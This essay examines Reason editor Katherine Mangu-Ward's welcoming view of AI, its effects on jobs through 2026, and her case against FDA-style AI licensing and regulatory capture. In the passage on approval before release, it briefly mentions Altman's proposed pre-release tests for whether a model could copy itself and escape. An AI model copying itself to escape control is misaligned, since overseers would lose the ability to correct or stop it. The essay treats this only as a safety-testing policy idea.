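# Katherine Mangu-Ward's Case in Reason for Welcoming AI and Keeping Politicians Away from It

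## What did Mangu-Ward write about AI, and when?

Katherine Mangu-Ward is editor in chief of *Reason*, a libertarian American monthly magazine. Its writers hold that government should limit individual choice and voluntary exchange as little as possible, and they apply that view to drugs, guns, speech and new technology. Mangu-Ward has welcomed robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in the magazine since 2015. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has also warned that politicians are likely to spoil the gains.

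According to her staff biography, Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward*, she started at the magazine as an intern in 2000, has also worked at *The Weekly Standard* and *The New York Times*, and studied philosophy and political science at Yale. None of this is technical training. Her fullest account of her outlook is an interview of 24 April 2024 with the podcast host Juliette Sellgren, published as *Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI* (2024). There she calls herself "a dilettante and an amateur" on AI but claims expertise in "the relationship between the state and innovation". By her own account, her views on what governments do to new technologies therefore deserve more weight than her guesses about what AI will do.

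In the same interview she called herself a techno-optimist. Techno-optimists believe that new technology is the main source of human progress and that people should welcome it by default. She aligned herself with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023, largely because of the people he credits in it. She said that anyone who takes inspiration from Deirdre McCloskey already has her "80% of the way there", and she also mentioned Virginia Postrel and Marian Tupy.

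McCloskey, an economic historian, argues that incomes multiplied in the modern era because people in north-western Europe began to respect merchants and inventors and leave them alone. Tupy edits HumanProgress, a website that collects statistics on rising living standards. Postrel edited *Reason* through the 1990s. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), she proposed replacing left and right with a division between "dynamists", who trust open-ended trial and error, and "stasists", who want somebody to direct change. Much of what Mangu-Ward writes about AI applies that division. Andreessen, the fiercest of the four, writes in his manifesto that deaths AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, are a form of murder. Mangu-Ward did not take up that charge with Sellgren.

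### From robots to chatbots

The sequence starts with Reason's April 2015 issue on robots. Mangu-Ward wrote the cover story, "The Robot Revolution Is Here", about why she wasn't worried about machines "stealing my job", as the subtitle put it. Reason's *Departments* page also lists her interview with Andrew McAfee of MIT about driverless cars and the future of work. In the same issue, her colleague Veronique de Rugy opposed a federal robot commission, Ronald Bailey suggested that autonomous weapons might be more moral than human soldiers, and Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote about sex robots.

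After ChatGPT's release, the discussion moved from physical machines to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Mangu-Ward's colleagues wrote most of *Reason*'s print coverage in 2023, especially Bailey, the magazine's science correspondent. In *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords*, published in the April issue, Bailey (2023) reported that a million people had signed up for ChatGPT within five days. Instagram had taken two and a half months to reach that number, and Facebook had taken ten months. Bailey also covered the faults. When one user asked which mammal lays the largest eggs, ChatGPT answered that elephants do, and gave measurements. Such fluent falsehoods are usually called "hallucinations". Bailey thought cheap automated propaganda was a more sinister prospect, but he expected the systems to keep improving and ended by welcoming them.

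In the July issue, Bailey (2023) responded in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* to an open letter from March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Bailey listed failed predictions of catastrophe. Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Paul Ehrlich expected famine to kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s, and S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution forecast that three quarters of animal species would be gone before 2000. The list is decent evidence that people who predict catastrophe tend to be overconfident. It is weaker evidence about human extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction.

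Mangu-Ward discussed AI on 27 March 2023, when she joined Matt Welch, Nick Gillespie and Nolan Brown on the *Reason Roundtable*, the editors' podcast, for an episode titled *Now Is the Best Time To Embrace Artificial Intelligence*. They spent about sixteen minutes on ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The show notes don't attribute particular remarks to any of the four, so the title is evidence of the group's mood but can't be treated as her own words. The notes list "The Robot Revolution Is Here", published eight years earlier, among the background reading.

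*We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (Mangu-Ward, 2024) is the opening editorial of Reason's February 2024 issue, but the digital edition of that issue came out on 21 December 2023 (Reason, 2024), and the editorial discusses events from 2023. The main one is the upheaval at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November and soon took him back. Her count of 191 AI-related bills in state legislatures "this year" also refers to 2023. Mangu-Ward argues that nobody knows where AI is heading, and that politicians are no more likely than the experts to find out. She also quotes Andreessen's manifesto, but only as the view of one faction among several. Four months later she told Sellgren that she belonged to that faction, though she added that by disposition she always had.

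### The June 2024 issue

*Reason* devoted its entire June 2024 issue to AI. Mangu-Ward's editor's note, *We Can't Imagine the Future of AI* (2024), calls it the magazine's "first-ever AI issue". But when she talked to Sellgren in April 2024, she mentioned a "previous AI issue" from "maybe eight or nine years ago", with a cover story about jobs. The April 2015 issue fits that description. Either issue could be counted as the first, since the words "artificial intelligence" don't appear on the 2015 contents page. But the slip, if it is one, suggests that she sees the argument about chatbots as a continuation of the earlier argument about robots.

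The staff wrote about AI and also used it to make the issue. They printed all text from AI tools in blue after asking ChatGPT for a colour. It suggested "a vibrant shade of blue" because people associate blue with intelligence, trust and reliability. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote a glossary of ten key terms, including "prompt", the input a person gives the system, and "large language model", a model that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Captions record how the art department made the AI images. Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that AI had produced almost all the pictures in the issue, and that readers would be able to see the technology improve from page to page because the staff had made the images over several months. Hands in the early ones might have the wrong number of fingers, but the tools and the staff's prompts later improved.

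She had also used AI to copy her voice for *The Best of Reason*, a weekly podcast in which the copy reads articles from the magazine. The company ElevenLabs built the copy, which she calls "Robot Me", from old podcast recordings, and she recorded only one new phrase, to prove that the voice was hers. The copy sometimes stumbles over names, and her children find it a little creepy. She says that she would never have had time to read the articles aloud herself, so the podcast would not exist without AI. In the editor's note she admits that the line between human and machine work, which the blue ink was meant to mark, is "almost certainly already obsolete".

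Reason's contents list for the issue includes articles on medicine, historical research, poetry, whether AI will help small firms against the technology giants, and how a plainly fabricated article got into a peer-reviewed journal. One piece treats AI regulation as a case of "Baptists and bootleggers", an economist's phrase for the alliance between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who stand to profit from it. Jessica Stoya writes about performers who license AI versions of themselves for pornography. "The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024", as the print contents title it, discusses the human choices that shape AI tools. A symposium gathers predictions from David Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others. The issue also includes an AI-generated analysis of George Orwell's *1984* and an AI-generated recipe for shrimp scampi. Not every article is favorable to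 AI. One argues that AI cannot solve the "wicked problems" of public policy, though the moral in its print subtitle is the libertarian one that new technology will never replace the need for markets.

Mangu-Ward builds the editor's note around Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist who died in March 2024 while the staff were putting the issue together. Vinge popularised the term "the Singularity" for the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and the future becomes hard to imagine. The argument is that a machine cleverer than its makers could design a machine cleverer still, and so on, and that people living before that point cannot foresee what such minds would do. Mangu-Ward calls it an "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, from which no light escapes.

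She begins with Vinge's record as a forecaster. For years he had predicted that the Singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2030. In a 2007 interview with *Reason*, he said more cautiously that if Moore's law, the rapid doubling of processing power, held for another decade or two, it was plausible that "very interesting A.I. developments" might come before 2030. Mangu-Ward writes that this prophecy "has already come true". It had, but it was easy to fulfil because it was conditional and hedged, and "very interesting" is a low bar. His bolder forecast, the Singularity itself, still had six years to run when she wrote.

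She then writes that new language models and chatbots had appeared every month while the staff worked on the issue, and that AI that could write code or book travel had gone from hypothetical to real. She expected the issue to become "rapidly, laughably outdated". She quotes a remark from Vinge's 1993 lecture on the Singularity, that ideas in science fiction used to take decades to reach the wider culture and now took more like 18 months. By 2024, she writes, it took minutes. She doesn't say so directly, but the implication is that a statute has little chance of keeping up with AI if a monthly magazine can't.

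Mangu-Ward wants the issue to capture AI as it begins to flourish, before regulators get the "chance to screw it up". She again cites the 2007 interview, in which Vinge thought governments would have a hard time blocking the Singularity but found it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert it. "They are certainly trying," she writes, citing testimony that Greg Lukianoff, of the free-speech group the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, gave to a congressional hearing in February 2024. Lukianoff feared a government monopoly on advanced AI or, more likely, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the established firms it oversees. A handful of companies would then dominate the production of knowledge with government approval. The testimony is weak support for "certainly trying", because Lukianoff was warning Congress about what regulation might lead to, and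 the passage she quotes cites no law that has had that effect.

The note takes its title from her next claim, that she is most interested in "what AI will do that we can barely imagine", more than in what it will do to people or for them. In support she cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram, whose interview runs in the same issue. Wolfram says that nobody can predict everything an AI will do, and that it will sometimes do things people didn't think they wanted. If people restrict it to what they want and can predict, he says, "it can't do very much". His remark reflects computational irreducibility, an idea he has defended for decades. It holds that for many programs, including some very simple ones, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If a capable AI is a program of that sort, nobody can work out all of its behaviour in advance.

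The trade-off Wolfram describes is real, but it doesn't settle how much freedom to allow. He describes the two ends of a scale, and most products sit somewhere between them. A bank can let a chatbot word a letter however it likes and still forbid it to move money. There is also a difficulty with resting optimism on ignorance. If nobody can imagine what AI will do, nobody can know that it will be good, and a person who fears AI could start from the same premise and ask for brakes. Mangu-Ward needs something else to tip the balance. In the interview with Sellgren she looks for it in the history of earlier technologies, nuclear power above all, and in what she calls "the opportunity cost of our fear". (An opportunity cost is the value of whatever one gives up by choosing one course over another.)

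She closes the note with Vinge's view that the Singularity will happen if it can, and that it may be "the most likely of the noncatastrophes". She writes that his "imaginative, nonjudgmental vision" should inspire readers. She doesn't mention that in the 1993 lecture from which she takes the line about science fiction, Vinge also asked how bad the era after the Singularity could be, and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility.

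### 2026

Her known signed pieces on AI resume in the summer of 2026 with *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), written for Reason's August/September issue and published online on 2 July. The title applies to the people Postrel calls stasists, who want to control the future. The article responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to give the federal government half the shares of the largest AI companies. Mangu-Ward objects that nobody knows which of these companies will matter or what they will become.

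On 14 September 2026 she returned to the *Roundtable* with Gillespie, Welch and Peter Suderman for *Is AI Really an Existential Threat?* (2026). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The editors discussed for nearly 22 minutes whether to believe the leading AI companies' warnings of one, and whether regulation would reduce real dangers or merely protect today's dominant firms from competition. As in 2023, the show notes do not record which editor took which side. This time the demand to slow down had come from inside the industry, from the chief executive of Anthropic, and other technology leaders had agreed.

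## What does she expect ordinary people to gain?

Mangu-Ward's view has hardly changed since 2015. She expects machines to take over chores people would rather not do, and to do them more and more cheaply. She expects anyone who used to earn a living from those chores to find other work.

Mangu-Ward (2015), in *The Robot Revolution Is Here*, counts software as robots, so she finds her house and office already full of them. Her Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, sweeps up her children's snacks, though it sometimes shuts itself in the bathroom and cleans the same patch until its battery dies. A $99 camera in the children's bedroom lets her have dinner next door without hiring a babysitter. In offices, software from Persado writes marketing emails, and one customer, Citi, reported that it raised their open rate by 70%. She points out that nobody is glad to hear that a task requires a visit to a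 bank teller. She expects machines to free people from such transactions, and people to spend the time on something better.

She acknowledges the pessimists' case, citing a 2013 Oxford study's estimate that 47% of American employment was at risk from computers and the political scientist Charles Murray's view that the latest automation was not creating jobs as earlier industrialisation had. She begins her reply with 1961, when *Time*, ten months into a recession, warned in an article called "The Automation Jobless" that automation was moving from factories into offices and that many new industries no longer hired more people than they put out of work. President Kennedy proposed retraining several hundred thousand workers. Unemployment then fell to about 5% by August 1964 and to 3.8% by February 1966, when President Johnson's commission on automation delivered its report.

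The episode shows how readily people blame machines for a downturn. It is weaker evidence that automation does no harm, because *Time* admitted that nobody had worked out how many jobs were lost to the recession and how many to automation. If the recession had caused most of the unemployment, the recovery would have brought those jobs back even if automation was eliminating others.

Her second argument, which she takes from Andreessen, is that pessimists commit the "lump of labour" fallacy. They assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. But when a machine makes something cheaper, customers have money left over, and somebody has to supply whatever they buy with it. She also cites a University of Chicago survey in which 76% of economists agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment. Andreessen reports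 a friend's objection that most people are like horses, with only their muscle to sell. He answers that he doesn't believe it and doesn't want to live in a world where it is true, but the second part of that answer is a wish. The fallacy is real, but exposing it shows only that there will be more work to do. People could still lose that work, as horses did, if machines can do it more cheaply.

Finally, she argues that nobody can foresee the new jobs. An 18th-century farmer, she writes, could not have imagined an IT support technician. She notes that Persado, whose software replaces copywriters, planned to spend its new investment on human salespeople. Another of her examples is Uber, whose drivers were earning more than ordinary taxi drivers, by the company's own figures. But she also reports that its chief executive meant to replace them with self-driving cars as soon as he could.

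### The bad parts of office work

By April 2024 the worry about AI had spread to people who work with words. When Sellgren asked what was most exciting about AI, Mangu-Ward named its effect on employment, which many people feared most. She expected AI to first replace "all of the bad parts of knowledge workers' jobs," meaning the tasks they hate and the tasks they do poorly. Routine writing is often both. Most people don't write well, she said, yet their jobs require them to write before they can do what they are good at. A tax accountant has to know the rules and then fill in the forms, and she thought everyone would be better off if software filled in the forms. She thought AI could also help with the paperwork that drug regulators demand, though she expected the government to spoil that opportunity.

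This is a plausible account of what workers would hand over if the choice were theirs, but often it isn't. An employer who buys software has reason to automate whatever is expensive and easy to automate, whether staff hate or love doing it.

For years, Mangu-Ward's own magazine, *Reason*, paid "a nice lady" to transcribe long interviews. Mangu-Ward said the transcriber was great but expensive, and one person can type only so much in a day. The staff kept checking whether software was good enough to use, and after years it was. The transcripts still have errors (she doubts that software will ever distinguish a speaker's references to the Libertarian Party from references to the libertarian philosophy), but they arrive almost at once and cost almost nothing. She thought the effects on how journalists use their recordings and notes were "all for the good".

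The magazine saved money and time, and its journalists gained searchable records of what people had told them. Readers may have gained a little too, if the savings paid for more reporting. The transcriber lost a client. Mangu-Ward doesn't say whether the transcriber found other work, what it paid, or how much of her income had come from *Reason*. The omission matters because transcription was a bad part of the journalists' jobs but all of the transcriber's work for the magazine. The babysitter in the 2015 essay is in the same position, and Mangu-Ward tells both stories as the customer, for whom the gain is obvious.

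The podcast in her cloned voice supports her case better. It would not exist without AI, so nobody lost a job to it. *Reason* could perhaps have hired a narrator, which she doesn't discuss. But cheap tools make it worthwhile to create small products that nobody would have paid a person to make, and counts of lost jobs leave out that benefit.

### A tutor for every child

The largest new product she has in mind is a personal tutor. She asked Sellgren's listeners to picture an hour of class with a mediocre teacher and 37 children, then to replace it with a "personal learning companion" such as ChatGPT, or with a curriculum that a language model had written almost for free. She said that the technology did not exist yet. Rich families have always been able to buy private tutoring, so ordinary families would gain the most if AI could supply it to everybody.

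She set a low standard for chatbots to beat, since each child in a class of 37 gets little of the teacher's attention, and a chatbot can answer every child's questions at once. But a good tutor also keeps a child working and holds back the answer until the child has tried. A pupil can easily close the chat window or ask the chatbot for the finished homework. Mangu-Ward doesn't say who would keep pupils working and make them try first. A teacher is the obvious candidate, which would make the software more an aid to the classroom than a replacement for it.

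### What has happened to jobs

The evidence up to the summer of 2026 favours Mangu-Ward on overall employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most detailed American study, uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%, which is slower but far from mass displacement. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026), between the two 1960s figures that she found reassuring.

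Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. This left employment in the most exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to firms hiring fewer young people, and they find little sign of extra dismissals. They also find that employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

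The three economists suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to give firms a reason to hire beginners. An experienced lawyer is glad to be rid of document review, but a new graduate was hoping to be paid for it and would have learned the trade by doing it. So Mangu-Ward can be right that AI removes the tedious parts of a job first, and people just starting out can still be worse off. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same work, the economists add that young people are losing ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers are gaining in those that rely on practice.

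It is uncertain how much of this AI has caused, as the three economists acknowledge. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

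Fairlie and Wu (2026) found less of an effect in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree through June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment in this group did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started, and found no significant increase. The two American studies conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a restaurant job disappears from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but the household survey correctly records that person as employed. The household survey is also smaller, so it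 can miss a moderate change.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said they were more productive, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years and also finds no measurable effect on early-career jobs. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for her calm. The business school's account of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), also describes new duties such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. French data look more like the American payroll records. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October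 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily was similar to that at other firms.

There is also some evidence about the unforeseeable new jobs she expects. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data. Those are about 40 and 75 people, so the ratio is rough. Workers also can't report losing jobs that firms never advertised, so a survey like this misses the loss that worries Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

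### Does AI still take only parts of jobs?

All of these studies describe the effects of weaker systems than those on sale at the end of 2026. The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields, gives an idea of how much has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. One client wants an engagement ring remodelled with a different stone, and another wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree surgeon. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

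When Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. By the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects out of 240, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The next best models in Anthropic's table scored about 21%.

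A freelance project is everything the client pays for, so with AI succeeding on 41.3% of projects, "the bad parts first" no longer adequately describes what it does to this kind of work. The order is also wrong. The Center for AI Safety found in its mid-2026 update that AI could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but still failed at transcribing music. Many illustrators would have preferred the reverse. Long projects didn't protect people much either, since the models succeeded on them about as often as on short ones. The Center allowed its best model at most $150 of computing per project, about a quarter of the average price of the human work.

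A job is still more than a string of projects, because an employee also has to notice what needs doing, remember what the boss said last month and clear up misunderstandings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Mangu-Ward's description therefore still holds for salaried staff in late 2026, but it has begun to fail for freelancers, who sell finished pieces of work one at a time, as *Reason*'s transcriber did.

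She has published no known reply to these figures, but the 2015 essay suggests one. She would probably point out that *Time* also thought in 1961 that the new industries were different, and that it was wrong. She would add that researchers can count the jobs AI takes but not the ones nobody has invented yet, so early tallies will look too gloomy. She would probably also point to customers who benefit, such as a tree surgeon who could never afford an animated advertisement and can now have one, much as *Reason* can now have its podcast.

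The point about customers is good, and the employment studies do not measure it. The point about jobs not yet invented is harder to assess, because no bad year for workers could refute it. It also offers little to a 23-year-old who needs a first job now. In the 1960s recovery, unemployment took about three years to fall to 5%, and the young Americans in the payroll data have been falling behind for longer than that.

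## Why does she expect politicians to spoil the gains?

Mangu-Ward thinks politicians are the people most likely to cost the public these gains. Her main statement of the case is the February 2024 editorial, *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which medicines companies may sell to Americans.) Without the jokes, the argument goes like this:

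1. Nobody knows whether AI will turn out well or badly.
2. Even the best-informed people disagree about what to do.
3. Politicians and regulators know less than those people.
4. So there is no reason to expect politicians or regulators to steer AI well, and they should not try.

Mangu-Ward writes that AI might bring a four-hour working week or wreck the economy, and that she is "supremely confident" nobody else knows which. Her example of experts disagreeing is Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, when the company had three chief executives in a few days. A nonprofit board with a duty to humanity controlled a business in which Microsoft had invested heavily. She concludes that even insiders could not agree on how fast to go, whether to trust the public with the technology, or who was running things.

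Several senators had already conceded that politicians know less. Mangu-Ward cites Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, in which Peter Welch of Vermont said Congress could not possibly keep up with technology. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might try to regulate it anyway. But the senators usually concluded that Congress should hand the job to specialists. Lindsey Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he thought should be easy to create. Mangu-Ward responds to this idea only by mentioning "bureaucrats" alongside politicians in her last sentence. She could have used a better answer from the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who warned that AI companies would easily outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientists.

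The last step of her argument is the weakest, because the companies don't know how AI will turn out either, and somebody has to decide what to release. Mangu-Ward partly admits this when she quotes Altman's remark that nobody should trust one company, or one person, with so powerful a technology, and adds that nobody should trust politicians either. Her best answer is a detail she mentions only briefly, that OpenAI had competitors, several of which offered a different mix of safety, profit and speed. If one company guesses wrong, its customers can switch to another, whereas everybody is stuck with a mistake by Congress until it changes the law. That is a good reason to prefer the companies' guesses when a bad guess mostly hurts the company and its customers, but not when it harms people who never chose the product, such as the victim of a fraudster who uses a cloned voice.

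### What politicians were proposing

Her figure of 191 state bills in 2023 comes from BSA, a software industry group, which reported a 440% increase over 2022. That implies about 35 bills the year before. The count shows how quickly legislators became interested, but it is weak evidence of how much they regulated, since most bills never become law.

In Congress, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley wanted a new AI agency, licences and more liability for developers. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had a milder bill, which Mangu-Ward still considered a huge new regulatory effort. President Biden had issued a long executive order in October. She counters all of them by quoting Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who pointed out that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution.

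Dick Durbin of Illinois had used the same history at the hearing to argue the opposite. He said the government gave online platforms room to grow, and he was unhappy with the results, including child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Thierer's precedent therefore persuades only people who already think the hands-off internet turned out well, which Mangu-Ward takes for granted.

### Approval before release

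Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged it safe. American AI companies have never faced such a rule. They release models when they choose, and courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards. At the hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, proposed a safety review like the FDA's for any system that a company wants to give to about 100 million people. The company would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms, and an agency could recall the product later. Altman wanted an agency to license any model above a certain level of capability. The model would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. IBM's Christina Montgomery instead wanted rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

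The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made the fullest published case for the FDA model in *Safe before sale* (2023), which came out in the same month as the online version of the editorial. The institute asked what the FDA could teach regulators of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. It took the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices as its model, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*. As the institute describes the FDA's system, the regulator approves the plan for testing a product before the developer carries it out, then evaluates the product's safety and effectiveness. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the industry, stresses that the manufacturer has to prove its product is safe, so the public doesn't have to prove that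 it has done harm.

This matters for Mangu-Ward's argument because a regulator can demand proof even if it can't predict anything. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. At first she did not know that it harmed unborn children, only that the company's evidence was thin. Regulators who knew less about AI than OpenAI does could still ask OpenAI for evidence.

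However, they would have to know what evidence to ask for, which is hard with a general-purpose model. A drug treats a particular disease, so a trial can measure whether patients get better, but a chatbot may write a poem or advise on a tax return. The AI Now Institute (2024), which wants more regulation, concluded that the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications and that the challenges of applying it to the underlying models might prove intractable. This is a stronger objection than any in the editorial.

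Mangu-Ward says almost nothing about the FDA. After the headline she names it once, to report that people at the hearing had mentioned it. Blumenthal was harsher, including it among regulators that he said had five failures for every success. She could have used the well-developed libertarian case against the FDA, which holds that officials have a reason to be too slow. They are blamed if they approve a dangerous drug, because its victims can be identified, but not if they delay a good one, because the resulting deaths are put down to the disease. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked had more than halved the number reaching the market each year.

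The same would be true of AI. If a regulator held back a good medical chatbot for a year, some people would get worse advice, or none, and would never know what they had missed. Delay might even do more harm than it does with drugs, because a drug is as useful after a ten-month review as before it, while a language model may be out of date. But the losses Peltzman pointed to don't cancel the harm Kelsey prevented. Whether requiring approval is worth the delay depends on how bad the worst products would be, which Mangu-Ward says nobody knows.

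The idea came back in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said companies should release future models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It lets the government check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The White House cut the review period from 90 days to 30 after becoming concerned that the order would interfere with innovation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)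 reported with approval that David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", insisted the order was no "FDA for AI" and forbade a new licensing system. So politicians did seek control over AI, as Mangu-Ward expected, but they gave up most of it over concerns about delay.

### Who gains from a licence?

Mangu-Ward also fears regulatory capture. She writes that a few companies with billions invested and a huge head start would benefit from rules they helped write. A regulator depends on the companies for technical knowledge, and paperwork that a large company can easily afford can ruin a newcomer. Hawley told the hearing that for a hundred years, regulated industries had usually captured their agencies. Even Marcus, who wanted an agency, warned that it might look busy while keeping out "the little players".

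The June 2024 issue described an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers" behind AI regulation, a term from a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politicians. In AI, people who sincerely fear the technology would be the Baptists, and the leading companies the bootleggers.

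Altman could be either. When he asked senators for a licensing agency, he also said that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Exempting small companies weakens the charge against him but doesn't rule it out, because the competitor OpenAI has most reason to fear is one about to outgrow the exemption.

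Mangu-Ward was less suspicious than her editorial suggests. She told Sellgren that people should always be alert for rent seeking, which means seeking profit through favourable government rules instead of better products. Altman's scathing response to the accusation made her wonder whether it was true, but she thought the technology was too new for anybody to have a secure lead to protect. She said that Facebook started asking for regulation only once it was well established, and that AI could be different, "but probably not".

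Then Altman changed his mind. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press. Two years earlier, his "number one" recommendation had been a licensing agency, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* pointed out.

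This doesn't fit the simplest version of the capture theory well. OpenAI was larger and better established in 2025, so a licence that kept competitors out should have been worth more to it, but Altman no longer wanted one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the changed mood in Washington. If so, a company in OpenAI's position asks to help write the rules when rules seem likely, and asks for no rules when it can get that. Senator Bernie Sanders claims, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, that the industry has spent more than $185 million to make sure the government does nothing. Anyone who worries about capture should worry about that kind of influence, even if they like the result.

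Greg Lukianoff's testimony, which Mangu-Ward quotes in her *Reason* note of June 2024, adds a danger that has no close equivalent in drugs or banking, because AI companies sell answers to questions. Graham wanted an agency that could revoke a company's licence, which would give companies a strong reason to make sure their models' answers don't annoy the government. Lukianoff thought this would create a framework for censorship. A rule limited to, say, help with making weapons would carry less of that risk than a general power to license.

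### The nuclear precedent

Welch told the 2023 hearing that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that AI should be no different. Altman called this "a great analogy". Mangu-Ward agrees that nuclear power is the best analogy for AI "in many ways", but she sees it as a warning. She told Sellgren that Americans saw a few horrible accidents and became so afraid of more that they constrained the industry until they had essentially strangled it. They underestimated how valuable cheap, clean electricity would be, and probably also how much safety technology would improve. She concludes that guardrails sound innocent but can lead to something much worse.

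She is right that the caution led to deaths. Coal, which supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have, kills far more people per unit of power, mostly through air pollution. But fear of accidents does not explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors. They ordered dozens a year in the early 1970s and only a handful in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that took ten years to build.

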